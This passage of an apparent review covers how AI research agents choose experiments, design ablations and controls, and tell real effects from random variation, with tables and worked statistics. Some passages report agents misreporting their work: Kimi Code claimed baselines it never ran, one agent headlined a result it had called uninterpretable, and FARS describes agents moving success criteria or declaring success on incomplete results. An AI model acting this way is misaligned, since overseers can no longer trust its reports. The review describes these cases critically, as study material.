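An agent also has to divide its budget between kinds of work, such as trying a new method or refining an old one. Yang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Model Research in AgentX*, studied this using records from an industrial system that improves recommendation models. Its agents can reproduce a method from a paper, follow up an earlier result, combine two earlier results, or diagnose a problem.

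Yang and colleagues replayed the system's history. A selection policy picks up to 20 recorded experiments, one at a time, and sees the actual result of each after picking it. Follow-ups and combinations become available only after the policy has picked the experiments they were built on. Before picking, an agent can read the first version of a candidate's code but not its results.

They compared five policies for choosing experiments. The fixed-rotation policy cycles through the kinds of experiment in a set order, and an agent picks the specific experiment. The bandit policy is the same except that it shifts towards kinds that have recently produced new records. Under free choice, the agent picks both the kind and the specific experiment. The other two policies use no language model. One picks at random, and the greedy one picks the experiment with the best-scoring parent. The table shows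 the average best AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) over three runs.

| Setting (experiments on record) | Starting AUC | Random | Greedy | Fixed rotation | Bandit | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (348) | 0.7737 | 0.7823 | 0.7791 | 0.7807 | 0.7825 | 0.7800 |
| B (26) | 0.8154 | 0.8231 | 0.8231 | 0.8231 | 0.8231 | 0.8231 |
| C (21) | 0.8168 | 0.8198 | 0.8198 | 0.8198 | 0.8198 | 0.8198 |
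| E (69) | 0.8154 | 0.8211 | 0.8209 | 0.8210 | 0.8216 | 0.8210 |

Fixed rotation did about as well as free choice, and in the largest setting random picking beat both. The bandit's narrow lead in that setting came mostly from one good run. The 36 runs that involved an agent took about 430 minutes and used 97.5 million tokens, most of them cached, while the two simple policies used no tokens.

However, this is a lenient test of judgement. In settings B and C, 20 picks cover most or all of the experiments. The records also contain only experiments that people and agents had already thought worth running, so picking from them at random is not the same as proposing experiments at random. In 46 of the 60 runs, the first pick beat the starting model by more than 0.001. In setting C, free choice found the best result sooner, after 10.7 picks on average, compared with 14.7 for fixed rotation and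 18 for random picking. But each policy had only three runs, and free choice ranged from 7 to 16 picks, so the difference could easily be luck.

The policies had a clearer weakness in setting A, where none of the 15 runs picked any of the 83 combinations. In the nine runs with an agent, no combination became available, because the agent never picked both sources for any of them. These policies gave little weight to what an experiment makes possible later, which can be a good reason to run it.

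Yang and colleagues also gave the free-choice agent written summaries of past experiments, but the summaries did not consistently help. The agent could already read the code and results they described, so this finding doesn't contradict the large benefit that Wang and colleagues found.

### Matching the next human step

Another way to judge a choice is to compare it with what human researchers did at the same point. Gong and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite the first one, two or three decisions from a project's code history and asked for the next. A language model then compared the answer with the real decision, awarding up to 2 points for acting on the same part of the project and up to 2 for the same kind of action, such as replacing or extending that part. Exact settings didn't count, so raising the batch size to 16 matched raising it to 32.

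With no help, the model averaged 1.33 out of 4 on 134 projects. The score rose to 1.62 when it had general lessons that Claude Opus 5 had drawn from the histories of 19 other projects. The model scored 1.33 with lessons drawn from the finished papers alone, the same as with no help, and 1.35 with lessons drawn from the same histories in scrambled order. The useful information seems to lie in the order in which researchers did things, which papers usually omit.

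*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) makes a similar comparison using 152 papers. It had Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, generate the idea, design the experiments and write the paper, and scored each stage by how closely it matched the human version.

The score measures how closely a proposal matches the researchers' decision, not how good the proposal is. Many of the researchers' own decisions did not last, and a better idea than theirs would lose 2 of the 4 points if it involved a different part of the project. Two examples suggest that the lessons may improve the quality of the advice as well as its similarity to the researchers' decisions. With the lessons, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a small test of which component needed fixing, instead of proposing a fix. But Gong and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the method, and nobody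 ran the suggested experiments.

### Trying a wider range of ideas

An agent that always picks the most promising candidate may keep picking variations on one idea. Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *FML-bench*, tested whether agents that vary their attempts more get better results. They converted each version of an agent's code into a list of numbers, e, so that similar programs have similar lists, and measured the average distance from the mean, ē:

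diversity = (1/n) Σ ‖eₜ − ē‖

Here n is the number of attempts that produced valid code. Zou and colleagues gave three agents up to 100 steps on each of eight research problems, such as learning from few examples or resisting poisoned data. The AI Scientist explored many directions in parallel, AIDE used tree search, and Claude Code refined one line of work. The first two agents used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Code used Claude Opus 4.1, all models from 2025.

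The AI Scientist with Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best result on four of the eight problems. Zou and colleagues report that diversity correlated with better results on five. The correlation was highest, at 0.84, for learning a sequence of tasks without forgetting earlier ones. They counted correlations with p-values up to 0.15, which is a lenient threshold. The correlation was slightly negative for privacy and for estimating treatment effects.

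They conclude that broad exploration works better, but the agents also did different amounts of work. The AI Scientist completed all its steps, AIDE between half and two thirds, and Claude Code only 7%, often because it decided to stop. An agent that makes seven attempts has less chance to vary them or to succeed. Claude Code still tied for the best result on one problem. The AI Scientist's attempts were more varied with GPT-5 than with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it won fewer problems with GPT-5.

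### Better scores and better understanding

Foster et al., Wang et al. and Yang et al. all judged the selection of experiments by the resulting scores. Their results are good evidence that agents can find improvements with fewer runs, but much weaker evidence on whether agents can pick the run that would explain an improvement. An ablation usually removes something that helps, so a selector looking for the highest score would rank it near the bottom.

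Yang and colleagues left diagnostic experiments out of their replay because a diagnosis helps by guiding a later repair, not by raising its own AUC. One case from their production system shows what a score-based selector would miss. A new model had raised AUC from 0.7737 to 0.7789, but its predictions were biased when the business used it. The agents suspected that the training penalty for biased predictions was too weak, so they made it ten times stronger in a diagnostic run. The model's learned correction hardly changed. The run's AUC was only 0.7751, but the result led the agents to stop strengthening the penalty and instead calculate a correction directly from the training data, which cut the remaining bias by about 23%. The diagnostic run was useful, but it didn't isolate the effect of the penalty because it also changed part of the architecture used in an earlier repair.

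An agent could in principle also use forecasts to choose experiments that improve its understanding, by estimating each experiment's expected information gain. To do this, it would need probabilities for the possible results. Wang and colleagues asked models only for a single best estimate of the improvement, and Foster and colleagues asked only for a winner. Neither answer shows how uncertain the model is. Wang and colleagues say that balancing immediate improvement against knowledge for later decisions is an open problem.

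### When to run a pilot

A pilot also uses part of the budget, and sometimes the agent already knows enough to decide without one. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, built this judgement into an agent. For each possible direction, the agent looks up earlier experiments from the same project and judges whether they provide enough evidence to decide. If they do, it pursues, revises or rejects the direction without a pilot. If they conflict or were run under different conditions, it has to state what is missing and design a small experiment to find out only that. For example, if a loss function has worked with small batches and the new plan uses large ones, the pilot only has to test the loss with large batches.

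After every experiment, the agent saves the result with a short lesson: the conditions under which it holds, what happened, and what that means for later spending. On ARC-Bench, a set of 25 machine learning research topics, the agent scored 0.674, compared with 0.596 for the best earlier system. Nearly all of the improvement came from the part of the score that measures whether the conclusions fit the results. Its code quality fell slightly. It also used 11.4% fewer tokens, but token counts don't measure GPU hours, so the results are better evidence of sounder conclusions than of experiments that use less compute.

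Another kind of pilot is simply the first part of the full run. *AutoBCI* (2026), which describes a system for designing networks that read brain signals, trains every candidate briefly. A language model then reads each candidate's code and learning curve and forecasts its final score, and only the leaders continue. For N candidates on K tasks, the cost in passes through the training data is

K[N e₀ + N_keep(E − e₀)]

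where e₀ is the length of the short run, E the length of the full run, and N_keep the number of candidates that continue. With one task, 20 candidates, short runs of 10 passes, full runs of 100 and 4 survivors, the cost is 200 + 360 = 560 passes, compared with 2,000 for training everything. Nothing from the short runs goes to waste for the survivors. The danger is a candidate that learns slowly at first and would have finished ahead.

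### When a small pilot misleads

Foster and colleagues measured how often pilots identify the right candidate. They took 1,000 pairs of candidates from old runs, leaving out near-ties, and asked which would lead to the higher score. Three leading models, working from reasoning alone, were right 65% to 67% of the time. An agent that could run pilots was right 78.5% of the time with five minutes, 82.8% with thirty minutes and 84.0% with four hours. Most of the gain came in the first five minutes, and even with four hours the agent was wrong about one pair in six. Not all of those errors were due to the pilot, since the "right" candidate was the one whose later descendants scored highest.

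Pilot experiments were more reliable on the full dataset than on a sample of it. Training for fewer passes or with smaller batches did little harm, but removing the learning-rate schedule or simplifying the data augmentation (the altered copies of training examples that help a model generalize) made pilots much less accurate, because many of the candidates owed their success to those parts. Shortcuts that affect all candidates equally are fairly safe, but a shortcut that removes whatever makes one candidate better is misleading. The agents chose their own shortcuts, with some hints, so some of these differences may be due to harder tasks rather than the shortcuts themselves.

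A first run can also fail for a reason that is easy to fix. In one experiment that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent combined two earlier models with AUCs of 0.7789 and 0.7756, and the combined model reached only 0.7741. The agent noticed spikes in the training loss, added a normalization step and got 0.7800. A rule that dropped any combination scoring below its source models would have ended the work after the first run. Repeated runs in that setting vary with a standard deviation of 0.0022, so the gain from the fix was probably real, but the 0.0011 lead over the better source model may not have been. In the bias repair, the first run of the new correction collapsed completely, and the same code then worked twice.

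Few of these studies test whether findings from a small model carry over to a much bigger one, which is the step that matters most to a large lab. The pre-training settings in which Wang and colleagues transferred records all used models of 100 to 190 million parameters, so the recipes differed more than the sizes. Yang and colleagues used findings from cheaper business settings to propose 15 experiments in a more expensive one. Five of them beat the existing model, while none of the seven experiments based on papers did. But the largest gain was 0.0008, which is smaller than the 0.0011 variation between repeated runs of the same model in that setting.

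## Designing ablations and controls

A badly designed ablation can credit a gain to the wrong part of a method even if every run works.

### From a method to a set of runs

A researcher starts by listing the parts that could have caused the improvement. Abramovich and Chechik describe a typical case, SmoothNet, a 2022 network that smooths jittery estimates of people's poses in video. The SmoothNet paper includes seven ablations, which cover the type of network, the length of video it processes at once, two terms of the loss function, and the way it represents and normalizes movement. The list should also include changes the team made along the way and may not think of as part of the method, such as a longer training schedule.

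For each part of a method, the researcher chooses between removing it and replacing it. The SmoothNet team could remove the loss term for acceleration and see whether the results got worse. Removing the network would have left nothing to test, so they replaced it with alternatives, including a transformer and a simple Gaussian filter. Removing a part shows whether the method needs it, while replacing it shows whether this version of the part beats another one. For example, a method might need some penalty for jitter but work just as well with a cruder one.

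An ablation should keep everything equal except the part being tested, which is harder than it sounds. Suppose removing a part reduces the compute for each training step by 20%. With the same number of steps, the ablated version gets less total compute than the full method. With the same total compute, it gets 25% more steps and trains on more data. The researcher has to pick the comparison that matches the claim, or run both.

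The ablated version also needs as much tuning as the full method. If a team tried 20 learning rates on the full method and then reused the best one for the ablation, the ablated version may perform worse because nobody tuned it. It should get its own 20 tries and the same number of seeds.

Before running an experiment, the researcher should write down what each possible result would mean, including which results would count against the hypothesis. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, examined 800 research projects that agents carried out alone in seven fields of science. In 44.6% of them, the agent set a condition for rejecting its hypothesis that the results could not realistically meet. One agent hypothesized that three topics were only beginning to merge into a research field. It would have rejected this only if more than half of the papers already combined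 all three topics, but by its own count only about 0.67% did.

### When two parts depend on each other

Suppose a method has two new parts, A and B, and the team has measured its accuracy with and without each one:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 70 | 71 |
| With A | 72 | 75 |

Most ablation studies remove one part at a time from the full method. Here, removing A lowers the score by 75 − 71 = 4 points, and removing B lowers it by 75 − 72 = 3. These losses add up to 7, although the full method gained only 5.

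The difference comes from the interaction between the parts:

interaction = 75 − 72 − 71 + 70 = 2

A alone adds 2 points and B alone adds 1, so the full method would reach 73 if their effects added up. It reaches 75 because the two parts together add 2 more points. Removing A lowers the score by 4 points and removing B lowers it by 3, since either removal also loses the 2 points that need both parts. Summing these losses therefore counts the interaction twice. Adding each part separately to the baseline gives gains of 2 and 1, which leave out the interaction.

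The figure the team needs depends on its decision. Dropping B from the finished method would lose 3 points. If the team instead wants to add B to another method that lacks A, a gain of about 1 point is a better guess. A team that has to divide the credit can average each part's contribution over both orders of adding them, which game theorists call the Shapley value. This gives A (2 + 4) / 2 = 3 points and B (1 + 3) / 2 = 2, which add up to the correct total of 5.

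Interactions can also be negative, which is more dangerous. If A alone and B alone each reached 74 and both together reached 75, removing either would lose only 1 point. The team might conclude that neither part mattered and drop both, which would lower the score by 5 points to 70. The interaction is 75 − 74 − 74 + 70 = −3, meaning that the gains from the two parts mostly overlap.

Testing every combination of n parts takes 2ⁿ versions of the method, while removing one part at a time takes n + 2, including the full method and the baseline. For five parts, that is 32 versions compared with 7. A reasonable compromise is to remove the parts one at a time and compare the sum of the drops in performance with the full method's gain over the baseline. If the two differ by more than chance would explain, some of the parts interact, and the team can then test the combinations it suspects.

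*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) removes one mechanism at a time from an agent system that does research. Without the mechanism that repairs failed code, the system completed 6 of 10 research topics instead of all 10, even with three attempts at each. The paper also describes an interaction between code repair and a debate among agents about which hypotheses to test. In its explanation, debate leads to ambitious experiments that crash without repair, while repair alone rescues experiments on poor questions. This is plausible, but measuring the size of the interaction would also require a run with both mechanisms removed.

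The same ablation shows how a comparison can become unfair by accident. According to the paper, the topics that the system still finished without code repair tended to be the easier ones. Averaging quality over finished topics only would therefore test the weakened system on easier topics than the full one. Comparing the two on the six topics that both finished would fix this.

### A confounded ablation and its repair

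A confound is a second difference between two runs that could also explain the result. Say A in the example is a memory module, extra layers that let the model look up similar training examples. Removing it lowers accuracy from 75 to 71, and the team concludes that looking up examples is worth 4 points. But the run without the module also used a smaller model, and smaller models usually score lower.

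The team can separate the two explanations by replacing the module with ordinary layers with the same parameter count and compute, while keeping B in every run and tuning all versions equally.

| Run | Memory | Model size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Yes | Full | 75 |
| Module removed | No | Smaller | 71 |
| Module replaced with ordinary layers | No | Full | 74 |

This control shows that only 1 of the 4 points depends on the memory, and the other 3 come from the extra size. If the control had scored 71, the team's original conclusion would have stood. The simple removal is still useful in practice because it shows what the team would lose by deleting the module, but it doesn't show why.

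*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, calls control of confounds the least audited part of how these systems design experiments. Specialists in causal inference routinely test whether an effect survives changes that would make a false effect disappear. According to the survey, few research agents include such checks.

### Recovering the ablations people chose

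The main test of ablation planning is AblationBench, whose revised version from Abramovich and Chechik has two tasks. In the author task, described in the opening section, a model proposes up to five ablations for each of 83 machine learning papers, which contain 230 ablations in total. Only experiments that the authors called ablations count, not ordinary tuning or comparisons with other methods. The reviewer task uses 350 papers submitted to the ICLR conference between 2023 and 2025. The model reads each full paper and proposes two missing ablations, which the benchmark compares with those the paper's reviewers requested.

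In the author task, a proposal matches a paper's ablation if it targets the same component, allows the same kind of change and, for replacements, shares at least one option. If the paper's ablation removes a component, a proposal to replace it with either nothing or a simpler one counts as a match. A proposal only to remove the component doesn't count if the paper's ablation replaces it with something specific. The reviewer task has a looser rule because many reviewers name a component without saying what to do to it.

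Three language models decide each match by majority vote. In the author task, they don't know which list of ablations came from the paper. On plans that people had already labelled, the vote agreed with those labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This is only moderate, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

The benchmark measures recall, which is the share of the human ablations that the plan covers, and precision, which is the share of the plan's proposals that match one. F1 combines them for each paper:

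F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-5.4 did best of the seven models that planned ablations. These are its average scores across papers:

| | Author task | Reviewer task | Average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Precision | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| F1 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.35 |

To compare the model with humans, Abramovich and Chechik asked 15 machine learning PhD students to each plan ablations for one unfamiliar paper from the author task, spending at least an hour and not using generative AI. They discarded five responses from students who didn't seem to understand the task or the paper. The other ten averaged an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.43 for the model on the same papers. Abramovich and Chechik identify this model as GPT-5.4 in the main text and as Qwen 3.5 in an appendix, but the two scored similarly on the whole author task.

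Dropping a third of the students probably raised the human average, and ten papers are a small sample, but the gap is large. Part of it may come from the model's longer plans, since the students' lead was bigger in precision, where they scored 1.82 times as high as the model, than in F1. Students could stop early, while models tended to propose a fixed number of ablations. Suppose a paper has three ablations, and a student and a model each find two of them. If the student listed three, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67. If the model listed five, its precision is 0.40 and its F1 falls to 0.50. Long plans are a weakness in an agent because every run uses compute, but failing to identify which parts matter is a more serious one.

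### Removal, replacement and the drift towards settings

About 41% of the authors' ablations removed a component and 59% modified one. Models found the removals much more often than the modifications. Proposing a removal only requires spotting an important component, while proposing a good replacement also requires knowledge of what other researchers would have used instead.

When models did propose modifications, they often suggested changing hyperparameters, the settings a researcher chooses before training. One paper in the benchmark describes a way to fine-tune language models without losing their common-sense knowledge. The method searches for training examples similar to the current one, and the paper's only ablation replaced this search with other ways of choosing examples. Qwen 3.5 proposed five ablations, which focused on settings such as the number of similar examples and the threshold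 for similarity. Changing these settings shows how sensitive the method is to them, but not whether it needs the search.

Agents in live projects may favour local optimization over larger changes to a system's architecture. In *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* (2026), three agents did this when they tried to improve a search system for telecom support tickets. By the paper's own account, this result may not generalize, because the study covers a single industrial task and few runs.

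A case from the reviewer task shows both the drift and a flaw in the scoring. The paper improves an attack that reveals whether a given record was in a model's training data, by leaving out less data when training the models that the attack relies on and by targeting only unusual records. Llama 3.1 405B proposed testing each change without the other, which would fill in the two missing cells of a table like the one for A and B. Qwen 3.5 proposed varying the number of records attacked and a setting of the method for finding unusual ones. Llama's plan was better, but it earned no credit because no reviewer had asked for it.

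Llama had the lowest recall in the author task (0.33, versus 0.48 for Qwen) but slightly beat Qwen in the reviewer task (0.32 to 0.29). Abramovich and Chechik read ten papers closely and concluded that Qwen follows the text more faithfully than Llama, which helps it find the parts of a method but not the missing experiments. GPT-5.4 led both tasks, so being better at one doesn't require being worse at the other.

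Putting the models in an agent scaffold did not improve their scores. GPT-5.4 had an average F1 of 0.35 with or without the scaffold, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B fell from 0.31 to 0.17. Another research agent, GPTResearcher, scored 0.24 on the author task. These agents could open the paper's files and work in several steps, but they couldn't run experiments, so they couldn't use the result of a small ablation to choose the next one. The test therefore doesn't show whether tools would help an agent in a real project.

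### How much a missed ablation means

Good proposals that match nothing seem fairly rare in the author task, judging by the check of GPT 5.4's plans in the opening section. They are probably more common in the reviewer task, where more than half of the papers have just one requested ablation. The requests are mostly sensible. In a sample of 50 papers, authors accepted the requests and added the experiments for 41. A match is therefore good evidence that a proposal is useful, but the lack of a match is weaker evidence that it is poor.

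The models may also have seen the papers and reviews during training. Memorization would raise the scores, so it can't explain why they are low. GPT-5.4's recall was higher on submissions from 2025 (0.39) than on those from 2023 and 2024 (0.33), the opposite of what one would expect if it had mainly memorized older papers. This is only weak evidence against memorization, because the 2025 submissions were also public before GPT-5.4 came out.

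A bigger problem is that AblationBench tested older models and has no results for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models improved rapidly from GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5 at choosing experiments that raise a score. They may also have become better at designing ablations, so a gap measured with GPT-5.4 is weak evidence about models in late 2026.

### Designing an ablation for a named part

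AblationBench gives credit for choosing the right component and change, but not for a sound experimental plan. *ABGEN* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests the plan itself, using 1,500 examples made from 807 language-processing papers. In each example, a model receives the background, the method, the main results and the name of one component, then describes an ablation of that component in up to 300 words.

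Experts scored the designs from 1 to 5 on importance (how much the ablation would reveal about the component's role), faithfulness (whether it fits the paper's main experiment), and soundness (whether another researcher could follow it without finding gaps or contradictions). At first, they did not see what the paper's authors had done.

| Source of the design | Importance | Faithfulness | Soundness | Average |
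|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.65 | 4.93 | 4.83 | 4.80 |
| Original papers | 4.70 | 4.90 | 4.70 | 4.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (best of 18 models) | 4.23 | 4.00 | 4.11 | 4.11 |
| GPT-4o | 3.88 | 3.67 | 3.91 | 3.82 |

The best model came closest to the experts on importance and fell furthest behind on faithfulness. It could usually describe an ablation worth running, but its designs were more likely to contradict the main experiment, for instance by using a different baseline, and so fail to keep everything else equal. Weak designs also commonly had vague steps or logical gaps, tested only a fraction of the component, or focused on something unimportant. The human figures are rough because they come from two experts working on 20 examples.

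Zhao and colleagues then took 20 poor designs each from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B and had experts write up to 50 words of feedback on each. After revision, GPT-4o's soundness score rose from 2.0 to 4.6 and its faithfulness score from 2.1 to 4.2. A short human review may well be an efficient way to improve a plan, but the experiment had no control group of designs revised without feedback. The researchers had selected the original designs for their low scores, so a second attempt would probably have scored higher anyway.

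Automatic grading worked badly. GPT-4.1-mini gave the human designs 4.82 for importance and 4.84 for faithfulness, and gave DeepSeek-R1-0528 4.80 and 4.85, missing a difference that the experts saw clearly. The best of 14 language models tried as judges had a correlation of only 0.31 with the experts' overall scores on individual designs. The experts agreed with each other far better, with kappas between 0.71 and 0.78. The judges in AblationBench have an easier task, since they compare a proposal with a known answer instead of assessing its quality. These judges are old too, but the result is a reason for caution about any study in which only models grade the designs.

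### Deciding what to vary and what to hold fixed

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) scores designs as part of complete experiments. Its 461 tasks come from 51 papers presented at two conferences in 2024. An agent receives a research question, an outline of the method and the paper's code with the relevant scripts removed. It has to design the experiment, write the missing code, run it and draw a conclusion. The design score is the share of criteria that the agent's design meets. These criteria include which variables to change, which to keep constant and what procedure to follow.

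The highest score for design was 20.6%, from Claude 3.5 Haiku in the OpenHands scaffold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the same scaffold, had the best score for code, at 35.0%, but scored only 16.0% for design. Kon and colleagues put the rate of misclassified design variables at 16.1%. The best agent got the whole experiment right, with code that ran, in only 0.5% of cases.

Those results describe the agents of early 2025. The later conference version, *EXP-Bench* (2026), repeats the same figures in its abstract. The scaffold also had a large effect on scores. Amazon's Nova Pro scored 18.2% for design in OpenHands and 0.1% in another scaffold. The model's judgement can't have differed that much between the two, so the lower score probably reflects agents that stopped early or never wrote out a design.

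### Controls in agents' own projects

More recent studies examine what agents do when they choose the whole experiment. Fei and colleagues examined projects from eight combinations of model and scaffold, with models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. In 52.5% of the projects, at least one experiment did not test its intended hypothesis. For example, one agent had to study a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an event happens in two groups. It simulated whether patients developed heart disease but recorded no times, so its data could not have answered the question.

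The study's totals also imply that roughly half of the projects lacked strong baselines or proper ablations. Another agent compared a simple, interpretable model with a neural network baseline for forecasting the energy load of a building's heating and cooling system, and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. But the network had barely learned anything, explaining under 8% of the variation in the data when the agent itself noted that over 60% was typical. In its review of its own work, the agent called the finding "uninterpretable", yet it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure. Either retraining the network or adding a forecast that repeats the last observed value would have repaired the comparison.

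An agent made most of these judgements. On 50 projects that experts had also labelled, it agreed well with them overall (kappa 0.75). However, Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for each type of failure, and they treat the type that includes missing ablations as less certain. Most of the projects were also outside machine learning, and some had no score to guide the agent.

An agent that plans a good control may not run it. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents write 117 computer science papers and told them to plan baselines and ablations before starting. They then compared the plans with the code and the finished papers. They counted a mismatch if, for instance, a planned baseline was missing from the code or the agent never ran a planned ablation.

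| Agent | Experiments planned per paper | Hours per paper | Papers with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 10.6 | 13.0 | 17.9% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5.7 | 6.8 | 20.5% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 13.2 | 4.1 | 33.3% |

Kimi Code planned the most experiments and worked for the shortest time, and unsurprisingly it dropped the most. In some papers, it also reported baselines it had never run. Claude Code planned almost as many experiments but spent three times as long on each paper. All three agents tended to compare their methods against older baselines, even when their own papers cited newer ones. A gain over an outdated method can disappear against a current one, so this choice weakens a paper's main claim regardless of its ablations.

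Zhang and colleagues also repeated the GPU projects using Codex with eight H100s instead of one weaker GPU. The average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10. They conclude that experiment design, not compute, limited the agent. The result suggests that faster hardware alone is not enough, but it covers one agent and 24 papers, and Codex may not have planned enough experiments to use the extra capacity.

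In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design experiments with help from a simulator that may be wrong, agents mostly did not pair a proposed structural change with a diagnostic experiment to test whether the change was right. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents struggled to find creative ways to fix research designs that AI reviewers had criticized.

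One response is to build the order of experiments into the scaffold. *FARS* (2026), which describes an automated research system, warns that an agent with a long plan may add experiments nobody requested, change the criteria for success or declare success on incomplete results. Because the agent also writes the report, these departures are hard to spot afterwards. The system therefore evaluates the main result before the agent moves on to analysis. If the main experiment does not support the hypothesis, the system keeps the negative result on record and spends no compute on explaining the hypothesis.

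Testing the full method first, and running ablations only if it beats the baseline, saves compute when the method doesn't work. But it can miss a useful component when the method's parts cancel out. If component A adds 3 points and component B subtracts 3, the full method ties with the baseline and the project stops, even though A alone would have shown a 3-point improvement.

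## Telling a real effect from random variation

If a method's score varies by half a point between repeated runs, a half-point drop in an ablation is little evidence that the removed component matters, and the most useful next experiment may be to repeat the runs.

### Where the variation comes from

A seed usually fixes a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. Their relative importance depends on the setup. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which Dodge and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 2,100 times with the same hyperparameters. Initial weights and data order contributed about equally to the spread in results. The blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) reports seven extra training runs in which the initial weights seemed to matter a lot and randomness during training very little.

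The choice of test questions also adds error. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) used a benchmark of 1,000 questions, which implies an error of about 3.4 percentage points either way. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large, so a paper that reports only the error from the questions omits the larger source. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that the choice of hyperparameters also had a marked effect. They recommend varying many sources of variation at once between repeats, which came closer to an ideal comparison while using 1/51 of its compute.

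This variation can change which option wins. In one experiment on training coding agents, *SERA* (2026) found that a setting of 0.95 did best with two seeds but fell 2.2% behind 0.92 with a third. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checked 34 metrics for comparing sparse autoencoders, which are tools for finding interpretable features inside a model. Only nine metrics ranked the same variant first with all three training seeds. An agent that ran one seed and built on the winner could have chosen a different option with another seed.

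### How much one pair of runs can show

Suppose scores from repeated runs of a recipe have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and one run of a new recipe scores 0.4 points higher than one run of the old. Both runs contain random error, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42 points. If the change did nothing, the new recipe would score at least 0.4 points higher about 17% of the time.

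The number of seeds needed for each recipe is roughly

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the effect to detect. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. Here n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.09 / 0.16 ≈ 8.8, so the team needs about nine seeds per recipe, or 18 runs. An effect half as large would need four times as many.

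Noise also lowers an experiment's expected information gain. Suppose the team thinks a real gain of 0.4 and no gain are equally likely, and counts any difference above 0.2 as a gain. One pair of runs then provides about 0.10 bits on average, and nine pairs provide about 0.60.

Using the same seeds for both recipes can reduce the number of runs needed, because some of the random variation is then common to both and cancels out. *ProbeAudit* (Guo, 2026) gives the standard deviation of the paired difference as σ√(2(1 − ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between runs that share a seed. With ρ = 0.6, the standard deviation falls from 0.42 to 0.27, and about four pairs are enough by the formula above. The benefit may disappear if the change alters the network's shape, since the same seed then produces different initial weights.

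Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* had 18 models look for ways to train a small language model faster. Prime Intellect reports that several of them decided on their own to rebuild their screening around shared random seeds, which let them detect smaller differences with the same compute.

Repeating runs of only the method or only the control helps much less than repeating both. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) describes an AI system's seed comparison in which the control ran only once. With a seed standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between the average of three method runs and a single control run has a standard deviation of 0.35. Two runs of each would lower it to 0.30 with the same compute.

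### The best of many useless changes

If a team tries 20 variants that do nothing, with one run each, the best will score about 0.56 points (1.87 standard deviations) above the true average. There is about an 85% chance that at least one will score 0.4 points or more above it. The best score tends to rise as an agent tries more variants, even if none of them has any effect.

Autoresearch, a program that the researcher Andrej Karpathy released in 2026, has an agent edit a training script, train a small model for about five minutes, and keep the change if the validation loss falls. This makes it easy to mistake random variation for an improvement. VentureBeat reported in *Andrej Karpathy's new open source autoresearch lets you run hundreds of AI experiments* that one agent tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 improvements. If one useless change in 20 looked like a gain, 700 useless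 changes would produce about 35 apparent gains. The improvements also carried over to larger models, where together they cut the training time on a public leaderboard from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. That is stronger evidence of a real effect, but it doesn't show that each of the 20 changes helped.

The lowest loss found so far never rises during a search, so even random changes produce a curve that looks like progress. *research loops* therefore compared agents with a policy that picks hyperparameter values at random, and repeated each condition ten times. GPT-5.5 made real progress, but GPT-5.3-Codex did worse than the random policy.

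A false improvement also distorts later results, because the agent compares every later change with a lucky score. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AutoScientists*, call this "champion pollution". Their agents accept a change immediately if it improves the score by more than two standard deviations across seeds. If the gain is smaller, they rerun the change with a second seed and keep it if both runs beat the current best.

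Requiring a change to beat the best score in two runs is better than accepting every gain, but it is still lenient. If the best score came from one ordinary run, a useless change has a one-in-three chance of beating it twice, since any of the three runs is equally likely to be the worst. The rule is stricter when the best score came from a lucky run, but then it also rejects more real improvements.

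Results also vary when a whole research project is repeated. Starting from Karpathy's original script, Gao and colleagues' system reached 0.9777 bits per byte after 50 experiments, while Autoresearch reached 0.9790. Three repeats of their system had a standard deviation of 0.0010, so a gap of 0.0013 between single projects could easily be luck. Their other comparison is more convincing because, over 100 further experiments from the same starting point, their system improved to 0.9730 and Autoresearch found no improvement.

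### Choosing by the test score

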